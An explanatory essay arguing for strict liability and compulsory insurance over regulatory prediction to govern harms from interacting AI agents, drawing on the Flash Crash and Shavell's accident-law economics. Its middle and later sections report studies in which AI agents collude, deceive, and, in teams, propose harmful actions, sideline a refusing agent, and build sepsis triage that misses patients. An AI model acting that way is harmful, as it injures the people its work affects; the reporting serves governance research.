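# Strict liability and compulsory insurance instead of regulatory prediction for harms from interacting AI systems

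## What is the proposal to use liability instead of regulatory prediction?

Strict liability with compulsory insurance is a proposed way of governing AI systems that belong to different owners and interact with one another. The firms that deploy the systems would pay for any harm that followed, and would have to carry insurance so that the money exists. This would give them a reason to work out beforehand what could go wrong, and regulators would not have to forecast what the systems will do together. The reasoning comes from the economics of accident law. A standard illustration of the problem, the Flash Crash in the US stock market on 6 May 2010, predates today's AI.

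### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, share prices were already falling on bad news about European debt, and by mid-afternoon the main US indices were more than 4% below the previous close. They then dropped a further 5 to 6% within minutes, recovered almost as fast, and finished the day about 3% down. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures on the S&P 500 share index, in the form of 75,000 E-Mini contracts. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

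The outcome then depended on other firms' programs. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very fast and avoid building up large holdings, bought the first batches and soon began to resell them, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with, according to the official summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster because it set its pace by volume. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas on an earlier occasion the same fund, selling partly by hand, had needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000.

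*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used the futures market's audit trail to measure a 5.1% fall in the E-Mini in 13 minutes, then a 6.4% rise in the next 23. The fall stopped after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Some individual shares fared much worse than the index. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had set their systems to pause after sharp price moves. These systems paused at about the same time, and some sell orders met placeholder bids as low as one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

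The crash is evidence that rules can miss an interaction between programs, but not that they always will. According to the official account, each program did roughly what its owner had built it to do. An inspector might have objected to the fund's program because it ignored the price while making a $4.1 billion sale, but to foresee a crash he would have had to know what the rest of the market was running that afternoon. US markets already had market-wide circuit breakers to halt all trading on very bad days, but none of them triggered. The SEC and the exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares only after the crash. However, the five-second pause in Chicago was also a rule, which an exchange rather than a government had set in advance, and it seems to have worked.

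It is no easier to say who should have paid. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the findings, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) saw "no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier price and let the others stand, so an investor whose automatic sell order went through at half the earlier price bore the loss.

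### Harm from systems that interact

The fund's program followed a very simple rule, whereas AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, can adapt to what they encounter. Increasingly, they encounter other owners' agents, which they trade with, negotiate with, delegate tasks to, or compete with for the same road space or computing power.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sorted the ways in which this can go wrong. They begin with three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ, and they use the word broadly enough to cover the exhaustion of a shared fishery as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation where the rest of society wants competition, for instance when the pricing programs of rival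 petrol stations keep prices up. They then list seven conditions that can bring such failures about:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not and can bluff or deceive;
- network effects, where errors pass from agent to agent, or many agents fail alike because they run on the same model;
- selection pressures, where competition favours agents with bad dispositions, such as deceptive ones;
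- destabilising dynamics, where agents react to each other's reactions, as in the Flash Crash;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats;
- emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has;
- weaknesses of multi-agent security, where attackers gain new ways in or spread an attack over many agents.

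Much of this is emergent harm, which several systems produce by interacting and none of them would have produced alone. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers mostly test systems in isolation, which can miss such harm. In a small demonstration, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI language model, on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. Cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle under the American conventions and to the left under the Indian ones, and either works if everybody follows it. When the two copies shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters designed this clash and tested an old model in only 40 scenes, so the results don't show how often anything similar happens on real roads. Still, two systems can fail together when neither has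 a defect, and in that case inspecting either one will not reveal the problem.

Regulators who want to write rules against emergent harm have a harder task than testers, because they must write them for systems that nobody has yet put together. The EU's AI Act sorts high-risk systems largely by their intended use, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that an agent's risks often come from new settings and new permissions that have little to do with that use. Regulation also assumes that people at the regulated firm know the risks and can control them, which *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies as a problem once systems act autonomously. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes the uncertainty as Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that both the outcome and its odds are unknown. Hammond and colleagues review some mathematical work in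 which chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of learning agents grows, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. They knew of no such case in the frontier systems of early 2025. If this behaviour does carry over to real agents, nobody will be able to forecast its effects in detail, including the firms whose foresight the liability proposal depends on.

### The terms

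Ex ante regulation consists of rules that a firm must meet before or during an activity, whether or not harm occurs. For example, after the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced a five-minute trading pause for any covered share that moves 10% within five minutes. Ex post liability is a duty to pay damages that arises only after harm has occurred. A driver may owe a cyclist a great deal for a collision but owes nothing for a near miss.

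Liability has two basic forms. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a firm whose AI purchasing agent jams a supplier's ordering system owes nothing if it tested the agent as a sensible firm would. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour who must pay if their pet tiger bites off your hand, however good the cage was. Most accident law uses negligence, and the economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, describes strict liability as a rule mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

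The developer builds an AI model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own business or affairs. One company can be both. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that offers a medical advice chatbot based on one of Meta's openly available Llama models. Meta is the developer and the firm is the deployer. Tran thinks that if the chatbot gives wrong advice, the deployer's responsibility is relatively clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled.

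A deployer can reduce risk by changing its level of care, which is how much it spends on precautions, or its activity level, which is how much of the activity it carries on. A retailer raises its level of care if it tests its pricing agent for a month instead of a day, and raises its activity level if it runs the agent in 500 shops instead of five. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It matters for interacting systems because courts judge negligence mostly by the level of care, but interacting agents may cause harm simply because there are too many of them.

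### The proposal in three steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever deploys an AI system pays for the harm it causes, however careful the deployer was.
2. The deployer must carry insurance for that duty.
3. Harm now costs the deployer money, in damages or in premiums, so the deployer and its insurer have reason to forecast the harm and reduce it.

Under this proposal, the state has to recognise harm when it occurs and find out whose systems caused it. That is a smaller task than predicting what a thousand purchasing agents will do to each other, though perhaps not a small one. The proposal assumes that firms know more about their own activities than the state does. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on four considerations, including this difference in knowledge.

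The first step requires strict liability rather than negligence. A court that applies negligence must decide what precautions a reasonable firm would have taken, and with emergent harm it must do so for an event that perhaps nobody foresaw. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user should reasonably have expected the harm, neither may be liable. Negligence would thus shift the forecasting problem from the regulator to the judge and leave victims of the least predictable accidents uncompensated. Under strict liability, as Shavell notes in his 2008 survey, the court need only observe the harm and does not have to assess how careful the defendant was.

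The second step, compulsory insurance, is needed because a duty to pay means little to a firm with no money. It also shifts much of the forecasting to insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats insurance as the way liability works in practice. If that is right, many deployers would first feel the rule as a premium calculated by an insurer. But compulsory insurance is itself an ex ante rule, because the government must decide in advance how much cover is enough, and that requires at least a rough estimate of how bad the harm could be. Regulators would therefore still have to make some predictions, though far fewer than they otherwise would.

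Weil has argued for most of this package, focusing on the most capable models and the companies behind them. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses compulsory insurance for both the training and the deployment of advanced AI. Harvard's announcement of his talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* lists the other parts: strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages (damages on top of compensation) for uninsurable risks. The version for interacting systems puts the first duty on deployers, since they decide where an agent runs and how many copies of it there are.

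Other scholars would give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that tort law, the law under which injured people sue for damages, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is a reply to them. *Acting with AI* (2026) makes liability depend on how people and AI systems interacted in each case. It treats strict or product liability as the straightforward answer where the AI was a bounded tool with a defect. It also concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where evidence about the interaction is unavailable, which is the case for much emergent harm.

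### Compensation and deterrence

Liability is meant to compensate victims and to deter harm by giving those who might cause it a reason to prevent it. The proposal rests mainly on deterrence, although for the small investor of May 2010 the whole point of damages would have been compensation.

Shavell puts deterrence first because liability is an expensive way to compensate victims. He cites estimates that the liability system uses up, on average, a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Insurance that people buy against their own losses compensates them at much lower cost. He concludes that if nobody's behaviour needed to change, it would be best to drop liability and leave compensation to insurance. The justification for liability therefore has to come largely from the accidents it prevents. For AI, this means that the proposal depends on the third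 step. If deployers and insurers cannot foresee emergent harm any better than a regulator can, or cannot do anything about it, strict liability will still compensate victims, but expensively and without its main justification.

Critics raise three objections. Harm may arise from interactions among many parties' systems, making it unclear which deployer should pay, or how much. Liable parties may be judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay the damages they owe. And no payment can repair some losses, especially deaths.

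## Why would strict liability lead deployers to predict harm?

A firm that has to pay for every accident it causes can save money by working out beforehand how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Steven Shavell's papers state this argument precisely and show where it fails, and he favours regulation for many dangers.

### Shavell's four considerations

In 1984, Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run.

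People usually know more about the risks they create than a regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone chopping down a backyard tree that may hit the neighbour's garage. No safety authority could know as much about that tree as its owner does. But a regulator needs no special knowledge to ban speeding past a school, because everybody knows it is dangerous. For some medical and ecological risks, an authority with its own experts may know more than the firms do.

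Liability is weaker when injurers can't pay for all the harm they cause or may never be sued, but safety rules bind them in both cases. A collapsing dam, for example, can do more damage than its owner is worth. A man with lung cancer may never learn whether his workplace, medical X-rays or something else caused it. When a harm is spread across many people, each may lose too little to make suing worthwhile.

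Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because courts and lawyers act only after someone is harmed, whereas inspectors must also check firms that never hurt anyone. In Shavell's rough example, the average accident costs $200 to settle or try and each firm has about 3 chances in 10,000 of causing one, so the legal system costs about six cents per firm. (His footnote gives 18 cents, which looks like a multiplication error.) Inspection would be cheaper only if checking a firm cost less than that, though he concedes that spot checks could save a lot. Compulsory insurance would reduce liability's advantage, since every deployer would need a policy whether or not its agents ever did any damage.

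Society mostly leaves ordinary accidents to lawsuits and regulates hazards to health and the environment, and Shavell considers this broadly rational. Interacting AI agents don't clearly belong in either group. A deployer knows its own agent's task and permissions, much as a landowner knows the trees on his land, but the harm may be as hard to trace to its source as a cancer.

### Care when the injurer always pays

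In the basic model of 1983, a firm spends an amount x on care. This lowers the probability p(x) of an accident, though each further dollar lowers it by less. An accident does harm h. Society wants the smallest possible total of spending on care and expected harm:

x + p(x)h

The total is smallest when the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. In symbols, 1 = −p′(x)h, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability of harm changes with care. Shavell calls this level of care first-best, and it is higher for firms that could do more harm.

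If the firm is strictly liable and always pays in full, its own expected cost is its spending on care plus its expected damages, which is again x + p(x)h. By minimizing that cost, the firm chooses the first-best level of care for its own h, and nobody in government needs to know h.

The regulator in the model knows how h varies across firms but doesn't know the h of any particular firm. It therefore has to set one standard for everyone, and the best it can do is require the level of care that would suit a firm with average h.

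In Shavell's numerical example, a firm that spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so about $7 of extra care halves the probability. The first-best level of care for a firm whose accident would cause h dollars of harm is 10 ln(h/10) dollars. Harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000 in steps of $1,000, with the same number of firms at each level. The average is $55,000, so the regulator requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care.

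| Harm from an accident | First-best care | Required care | Care plus expected harm, first-best | Care plus expected harm, under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $69.08 | $86.12 | $79.08 | $87.94 |
| $30,000 | $80.06 | $86.12 | $90.06 | $91.58 |
| $55,000 | $86.12 | $86.12 | $96.12 | $96.12 |
| $100,000 | $92.10 | $86.12 | $102.10 | $104.31 |

Under the uniform standard, every firm that could do less than $55,000 of harm spends too much, and every firm that could do more spends too little. The least dangerous firms overspend by $17 and the most dangerous underspend by $6, and strict liability removes both errors.

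However, the gain in this example is small. The average cost of care and expected harm combined is about $96.10 per firm under the standard and $94.60 under strict liability, a difference of less than 2%. A regulator could remove more than half of that difference if it could sort firms into two groups, above and below the average, and set a standard for each. The advantage of strict liability depends on how much firms differ in ways a regulator cannot see. Firms using AI agents could differ widely, since the same agent may do little damage when it orders stationery and a great deal when it can move money.

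The model also assumes that both sides know more than they would in practice. Its regulator knows exactly how care affects the probability of an accident, which regulators of interacting agents don't know. Its firms know exactly how much harm, in dollars, they could cause.

### Paying to find out

The proposal requires deployers to want to discover risks they don't know about, as well as to act on those they do. Shavell's numbers can illustrate this too. Suppose a firm thinks it equally likely that an accident with its agents would do $10,000 or $100,000 of harm. If it stays ignorant, it spends $86.12 on care, for the same reason as the regulator, and its total cost averages $96.12. If it learns which amount is correct before choosing its level of care, it spends $69.08 or $92.10 on care, and its total cost averages about $90.60. A strictly liable firm would therefore pay up to about $5.50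 for a study that told it which amount to expect.

Two 1992 papers, Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* and another he wrote with Louis Kaplow, found that strict liability leads injurers to gather as much information as is best for society and then take the right level of care. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) traces the general result to these papers. The information might come from engineering studies, legal advice on likely damages, or experts who know what safety improvements would cost. A deployer of AI agents might run trials against other firms' agents. It has to do this before deciding how to deploy its own, because what it learns from an accident comes too late to prevent it.

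Both 1992 papers leave out insurance, which the AI proposal makes compulsory. Bajtelsmit and Thistle include it and find that firms may then prefer not to learn how risky they are. Suppose the firm in the example above can buy full cover at a fair price. If it doesn't investigate, it will pay $96.12 for care and premium together. If it does, it will pay either $79 or $102. The average cost of investigating is lower, but a firm that dislikes risk enough will choose the certain $96.12. Bajtelsmit and Thistle use the term "classification risk" for the chance of being placed in the more expensive group. Insurance therefore weakens the claim that strict liability makes firms investigate, but it doesn't remove the incentive altogether, because, as they note, insurers commonly renew policies every year and can raise the premium after a bad record.

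### Strict liability or negligence

A negligence rule can lead firms to take the same level of care as strict liability. If the court knows the first-best level and treats it as reasonable care, a firm will spend that amount, because meeting the standard costs it less than falling short and paying damages. Shavell assumes strict liability in the 1983 model but says that negligence would give essentially the same results. The reasons to prefer strict liability are outside that model and concern what courts can know and how much of the activity firms carry on.

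Under a negligence rule, the judge would have to do the forecasting. A judge has an advantage over a regulator because the case comes after the accident, when the harm is visible, but the court still needs p(x) to work out how much care was reasonable. A tax on each agent's expected harm would make deployers take that harm into account, but someone would have to estimate it first. In his survey of accident law, Shavell gives the example of ice on a pavement, where it is arguably easier to measure the injuries afterwards than to work out the expected harm.

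Courts' mistakes about reasonable care also change what firms do. Firms that can't predict the standard tend to spend too much on care, and firms that can predict it mostly comply, even when the court has set it wrongly. Some precautions never enter the standard, because courts cannot easily observe them or judge how much of them is enough. In his 1980 paper, Shavell gives the example of research into safety technology, which firms under negligence will do too little of if courts leave it out of reasonable care. A deployer's study of how its agents behave among other firms' agents could easily be left out for the same reasons. But Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Kaplow and Shavell expected negligence to produce too much information-gathering, because a firm that meets the standard escapes liability. In Shavell's 1992 paper, the outcome depends on the details of the negligence rule.

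Strict liability may also leave the insurer with less information. Lando, in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule*, points out that a victim who will receive damages in any case may have no reason to report what the injurer did, so the insurer is less able to judge how careful its customer was. An AI agent's logs might supply that information if the deployer keeps them and lets the insurer read them.

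Strict liability has a clearer advantage in controlling activity levels, meaning how often a firm runs its agent. Take the most dangerous firm in the table and suppose that each run requires $92.10 of care and still leaves $10 of expected harm. If a run is worth $95 to the firm, it will go ahead under negligence, because it has taken reasonable care and others bear the $10. Society loses about $7 on every run. Under strict liability, each run costs the firm $102.10, so it stops. In a competitive market, strict liability reduces activity by raising prices. In Shavell's example, strictly liable taxi drivers must charge enough to cover the harm to pedestrians they injure, so people take fewer taxis. Courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligence, but they would then have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how many agents a retailer should run.

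This advantage shrinks when victims also choose how much risk to run. The usual form of strict liability for such cases lets victims recover only if they took reasonable care. They then take care, but they have no reason to cut back their activity. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and losses can get both sides' activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The law therefore has to choose whose activity is more important to limit. He uses this to explain why the law reserves strict liability for things like wild animals and unusually hazardous work, where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victim is going about daily life.

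Strict liability makes most sense for harm to bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot. Its advantage over negligence is much less certain between deployers. A trading firm that loses money when its agent interacts with another firm's agent chose to enter the same market with the same kind of machine. If the firm can recover only after showing that its own agent was reasonably safe, the court must again judge what reasonable care means for interacting agents.

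### Deployer, developer or platform

Strict liability still requires the law to decide who pays. According to FindLaw's summary of the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 work, tort law should, apart from doing justice, minimise the combined cost of accidents, preventing them, insuring against them and running the system. It follows that the loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed a test for when to impose strict liability. It compared the test with the reasoning behind a proposal to hold hospitals and blood banks strictly liable when a transfusion gives a patient hepatitis, a case in which the patient can do very little about the blood.

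At least three parties could be the cheapest avoider of harm from interacting AI agents: the deployer, the developer, and the platform where the agents meet, such as an exchange or an online marketplace. There is a strong case for the deployer, because it chooses the agent's task, its permissions, and the number of copies, and only the deployer can weigh the risk of another run against its value. In the Flash Crash, the fund could probably have given its selling program a price limit at little cost.

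The developer may be able to prevent harm at lower cost when the fault is in the model itself. One repair by the developer can protect every deployer, whereas 500 deployers would each have to find a way around the fault. In principle, holding only the deployers liable might be enough, because they would pay less for risky models and so push developers to improve them. Whether this works depends on what deployers can observe. Shavell considers restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they choose the careful restaurants. If they know only the average risk, a careful restaurant cannot charge more for its meals, so no restaurant has a reason to take care. Deployers choosing between AI models are in the diners' position, so the harder it is for them to tell a safe model from a risky one, the stronger the case for holding the developer directly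 liable.

Ordinary product law would not always make the developer strictly liable. According to *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), strict liability typically covers manufacturing defects, such as a mouse in a bottled drink. Negligence is the main approach to design defects, which affect every unit. A flaw in an AI model is in every copy, so it looks more like a design defect. If someone sued the developer, the court would again have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Weil's proposal would change this by holding developers of the most capable models strictly liable.

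A platform sees traffic that no single deployer or developer sees, and it can stop everybody at once. In the Flash Crash, for example, the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the market then recovered. But the exchange did not decide to sell 75,000 contracts, and if it had to pay for every loss on its market, it might shut out useful traders along with dangerous ones.

The law can already reach such parties through vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for harm done by another, as an employer does for its employees. Shavell's two main reasons for it are that the party held liable may know more about the risk, and that its assets are at stake as well as the injurer's. That party may be able to train the injurer, supply safer equipment or refuse its services altogether, as an architect can by declining to certify that a hotel would survive an earthquake. Similarly,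 a developer could change its model or cut off a reckless deployer, and a platform could refuse an agent access. But more defendants mean more litigation. Shavell would not hold a homeowner liable for an accident caused by a truck on its way to deliver to the house, because the homeowner has too little influence over the risk to justify the cost of litigation.

Calabresi's idea also assumes, as Shavell notes, that one party's precautions are enough to prevent the accident, so only the party that can take them more cheaply needs to do so. The Flash Crash may have been such a case, if either a price limit or an earlier pause would have prevented it. But where safety depends on what several firms do together, there is no single cheapest avoider, and this limit matters particularly for emergent harm.

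Even when one party could have avoided the harm most cheaply, a court may struggle to identify it. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's view that strict liability is valuable in a world of changing technology because courts do not have to ask what was foreseeable or who could have avoided the harm more cheaply. If he is right, the law should name the liable party in advance for a whole class of cases. For harm to bystanders, the deployer is the best default because it controls where the agent runs and how often. This rule will sometimes hold the wrong party liable, most obviously when a hidden fault in a widely used model causes the harm. In those cases, vicarious liability for the developer would be worth its extra cost.

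### The conditions

The result that a firm will choose the right level of care assumes that its own costs match society's, x + p(x)h. The firm must therefore be able to pay all of h, because it has no financial reason to guard against damages beyond what it owns. Victims must also be certain to sue and win. If a firm expects to pay in only half the cases, it will treat $100,000 of harm as $50,000. The firm must also know h and how its precautions change the probability of an accident, or be able to find out at a reasonable cost.

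The model also has only one injurer, so p(x) depends on a single firm's care, but the probability of an accident between two agents depends on what both deployers do. If each deployer expects to pay half the damages, preventing a dollar of harm saves it only 50 cents, so it will spend too little on care.

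## Can deployers foresee what regulators cannot?

Strict liability gives a deployer a reason to look for danger, but it can't make an unpredictable interaction predictable. If two firms' purchasing agents bid each other into ruinous contracts, the deployers will pay for the damage even if no amount of study would have revealed the danger. How much the proposal would achieve therefore depends on who, if anyone, could have foreseen the harm. The deployer may know most about the risk, as Shavell's landowner does about his tree. A regulator or a platform may know more, because it sees everybody's agents while each deployer sees only its own.

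### What tests of single agents can predict

A deployer can most easily test its own agent alone, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that such tests often don't show how agents behave in groups. If they did, deployers would already have much of the foresight that the proposal expects of them.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on real cases in which US agencies had acted against a company, so the client's goal gave the consultant a reason to propose something harmful. Another AI model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused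 more jobs, and refusals received perfect scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Refusing did little good within a team because the other agents stopped emailing the one that refused and carried on.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the gap between how teams and single agents behave is smaller for more capable models. A single agent, or a team of one manager and eight programmers, had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the data, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points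 lower than the single agents' programs did. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. On another task, a news recommender that had to trade off views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Deployers could not have predicted these results by testing each model alone or by testing the same team on a different job.

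The owner of such a team could still find the problem by testing the whole team, and could do a lot to fix it. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own modules. On the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and tried less often to repair it. Across models, these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on that task, though the link was much weaker for the news recommender. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority to repair anything in the project and have the manager write down the safety requirements. But agents from different firms have no common manager, so a deployer can use this remedy only for harm among its own agents.

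In one experiment, tests on single agents predicted group behaviour. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated social networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent learned only how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. The researchers also asked single agents the same question, 200 times for each combination of post and numbers. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share the post almost never shared it. One that saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Forecasts that used both numbers closely matched how far the posts spread, including how many initial sharers were needed to set off a mass cascade. Forecasts that used only the fraction, which is one in five in both cases, were wrong, and for three of the four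 posts they predicted cascades from too few initial sharers.

This was an easy case, since the agents had no memory, ran on one small model and could only answer yes or no. The forecasts also required knowing how many accounts the agents across the network followed, which a platform would know and a deployer usually wouldn't. Even good information about neighbours may not be enough to forecast how a group will behave. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) used 9,455 published simulation runs of how opinions form, and found that such information improved forecasts of an individual agent's next opinion in all 16 public-data settings. It improved forecasts of the group only under some conditions, since errors about individuals can spread through the population.

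Testing agents one at a time can't guarantee the safety of a group. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. It does not show that dangerous pairs are common.

In these studies of teams and networks, all three groups that ran agents side by side used one model at a time, and none tested rival firms' agents with conflicting goals. That leaves a large gap in the evidence, because the deployers of such agents would be compensating people harmed by one another's systems.

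### When a regulator or platform knows more

In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell considered a regulator with information that firms lack. The harm from an accident is h = h1 + h2. Each firm knows h1, which depends on its own circumstances. Only the regulator knows h2, which is the same for every firm. Shavell doesn't discuss interaction, but h2 can stand for the extra harm that arises because other firms' agents are running too. This is a simplification, because the extra harm from real interaction would vary between firms, and interaction would also change the probability of an accident.

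In his example, h1 ranges from $0 to $90,000, and h2 is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Firms know those odds, so they behave roughly as if h2 were $10,000. Each firm has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued if it causes harm. The table applies his formulas to a firm whose h1 is $30,000.

| Common harm, h2 | First-best care | Care the firm chooses under liability | Required care, regulation alone | Required care, regulation plus liability |
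|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $80.06 | $81.89 | $84.12 | none |
| $10,000 | $82.94 | $81.89 | $86.12 | $70 |
| $20,000 | $85.17 | $81.89 | $87.80 | $81 |

The firm spends the same amount in every row because it can't observe h2. Like nearly all the other firms, it spends too little when h2 is $20,000 and too much when h2 is zero. The small shortfall at $10,000 comes from the chance that nobody sues. Liability alone beats regulation alone in this example because the regulator can't see h1, which varies much more than h2. When h2 is $10,000 or $20,000, the best policy is liability plus a minimum standard. The $81 standard affects only firms with an h1 below about $27,000, because the others already spend more.

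These mistakes cost little because h2 is never large. Suppose instead that a firm expects h2 to be $10,000 when it is really $1 million, and that it can pay any damages and will certainly face a lawsuit. If its h1 is $30,000, it will spend $83 on care, and its care and expected harm will total about $340. If it had known the true h2, the total would have been about $125. Shavell shows more generally that regulation does better than liability when h2 is much larger than firms expect. This is a problem for the proposal, because people worry most about interactions whose effects are far bigger than any one deployer would guess.

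However, the regulator may not need to write a rule if it can publish what it knows. Shavell assumes that it doesn't share this knowledge with firms, because information about risk is sometimes too complex or technical to pass on. If firms could understand the information, each could adjust its own care, and the regulator still wouldn't have to know h1. An online marketplace could publish how many agents trade on it and how many of them run on the same model. Tran points to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms and regulators run controlled trials, as a way to find risks that ordinary assessments miss. A sandbox containing many firms' agents might give a first estimate of h2 before anyone got hurt.

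### When nobody knows

Sometimes nobody yet knows how much harm interacting AI systems might cause, but research could reveal it. Shavell showed in 1992 that strictly liable firms do as much research as is best for society. His result concerns firms that know what they might discover, like the firm in the earlier example, which faced two possible amounts of harm.

That firm was also investigating only its own risk, whereas a discovery about how AI systems interact would be useful to every deployer in the market. Suppose a study is worth $5.50 to each of 20 deployers, as it was to that firm. Together they would gain $110, but none of them would pay the $50 cost alone. Nobody will do the study unless the deployers share the cost or an insurer, a platform or the government pays for it.

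Liability can also distort the testing that firms do. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* studies product harm that nobody can detect until some consumers have suffered it. It finds that under strict liability the seller may test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little, because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result. A deployer that tests its agents against other firms' agents would probably face the same temptations, and secret results don't help other deployers.

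If research can't settle the matter, liability can still encourage precautions that work against many kinds of accident. To choose them, a deployer needs only a rough guess at how often accidents will happen and how bad they will be, not a forecast of what will go wrong. Suppose a retailer runs 500 purchasing agents and estimates, from past surprises in its trade, a 1 in 500 chance each year of some unidentified event costing other people $5 million. Under strict liability, this risk costs the retailer an average of $10,000 a year, or $20 per agent, so it would switch off any agent that earns less than $20 a year. A cap on each agent's spending that limited the damage to $1 million would save $8,000 a year in expected damages, so the retailer would install it if it cost less than that. The retailer can value spare capacity, such as extra stock or staff who can take over the ordering, in the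 same way.

Cutting activity may be especially effective at reducing harm from interactions, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. If every deployer halved its number of agents, the number of possible pairs would fall by about three quarters, but a single deployer that did so would only halve the number of pairs between its agents and everyone else's.

A shut-off point can work before anyone knows what has gone wrong. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange paused trading months before investigators had reconstructed what happened. A regulator can also order pauses and spending caps without a detailed forecast. In these cases, a deployer may understand the danger no better than the regulator, but it knows what an idle agent or an extra warehouse would cost it, so it can choose the cheapest precaution.

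Liability also responds to experience. After a loss, the deployer's premiums and prices go up, so the activity shrinks before anyone has written a new rule. This correction comes too late for the first victims, and if the first accident is enormous, most of the harm may already have been done.

### Losses that nobody has imagined

A harder objection is that a firm cannot weigh a harm it has not imagined. In the basic model, a firm multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results. A kind of harm the firm has not thought of is missing from the sum, so the size of the liability makes no difference. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) distinguishes this unawareness from ambiguity, in which people can list the possible outcomes but struggle to assign them probabilities. Its extreme example is that nobody in the 1980s realised that supporting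 anti-Soviet fighters in Afghanistan could lead to the destruction of the World Trade Center.

But people can expect surprises without being able to describe them. The retailer with 500 agents did this when it budgeted for an unidentified event. Economic theory also allows for this. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a model by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø in which a person expects her own awareness to grow.

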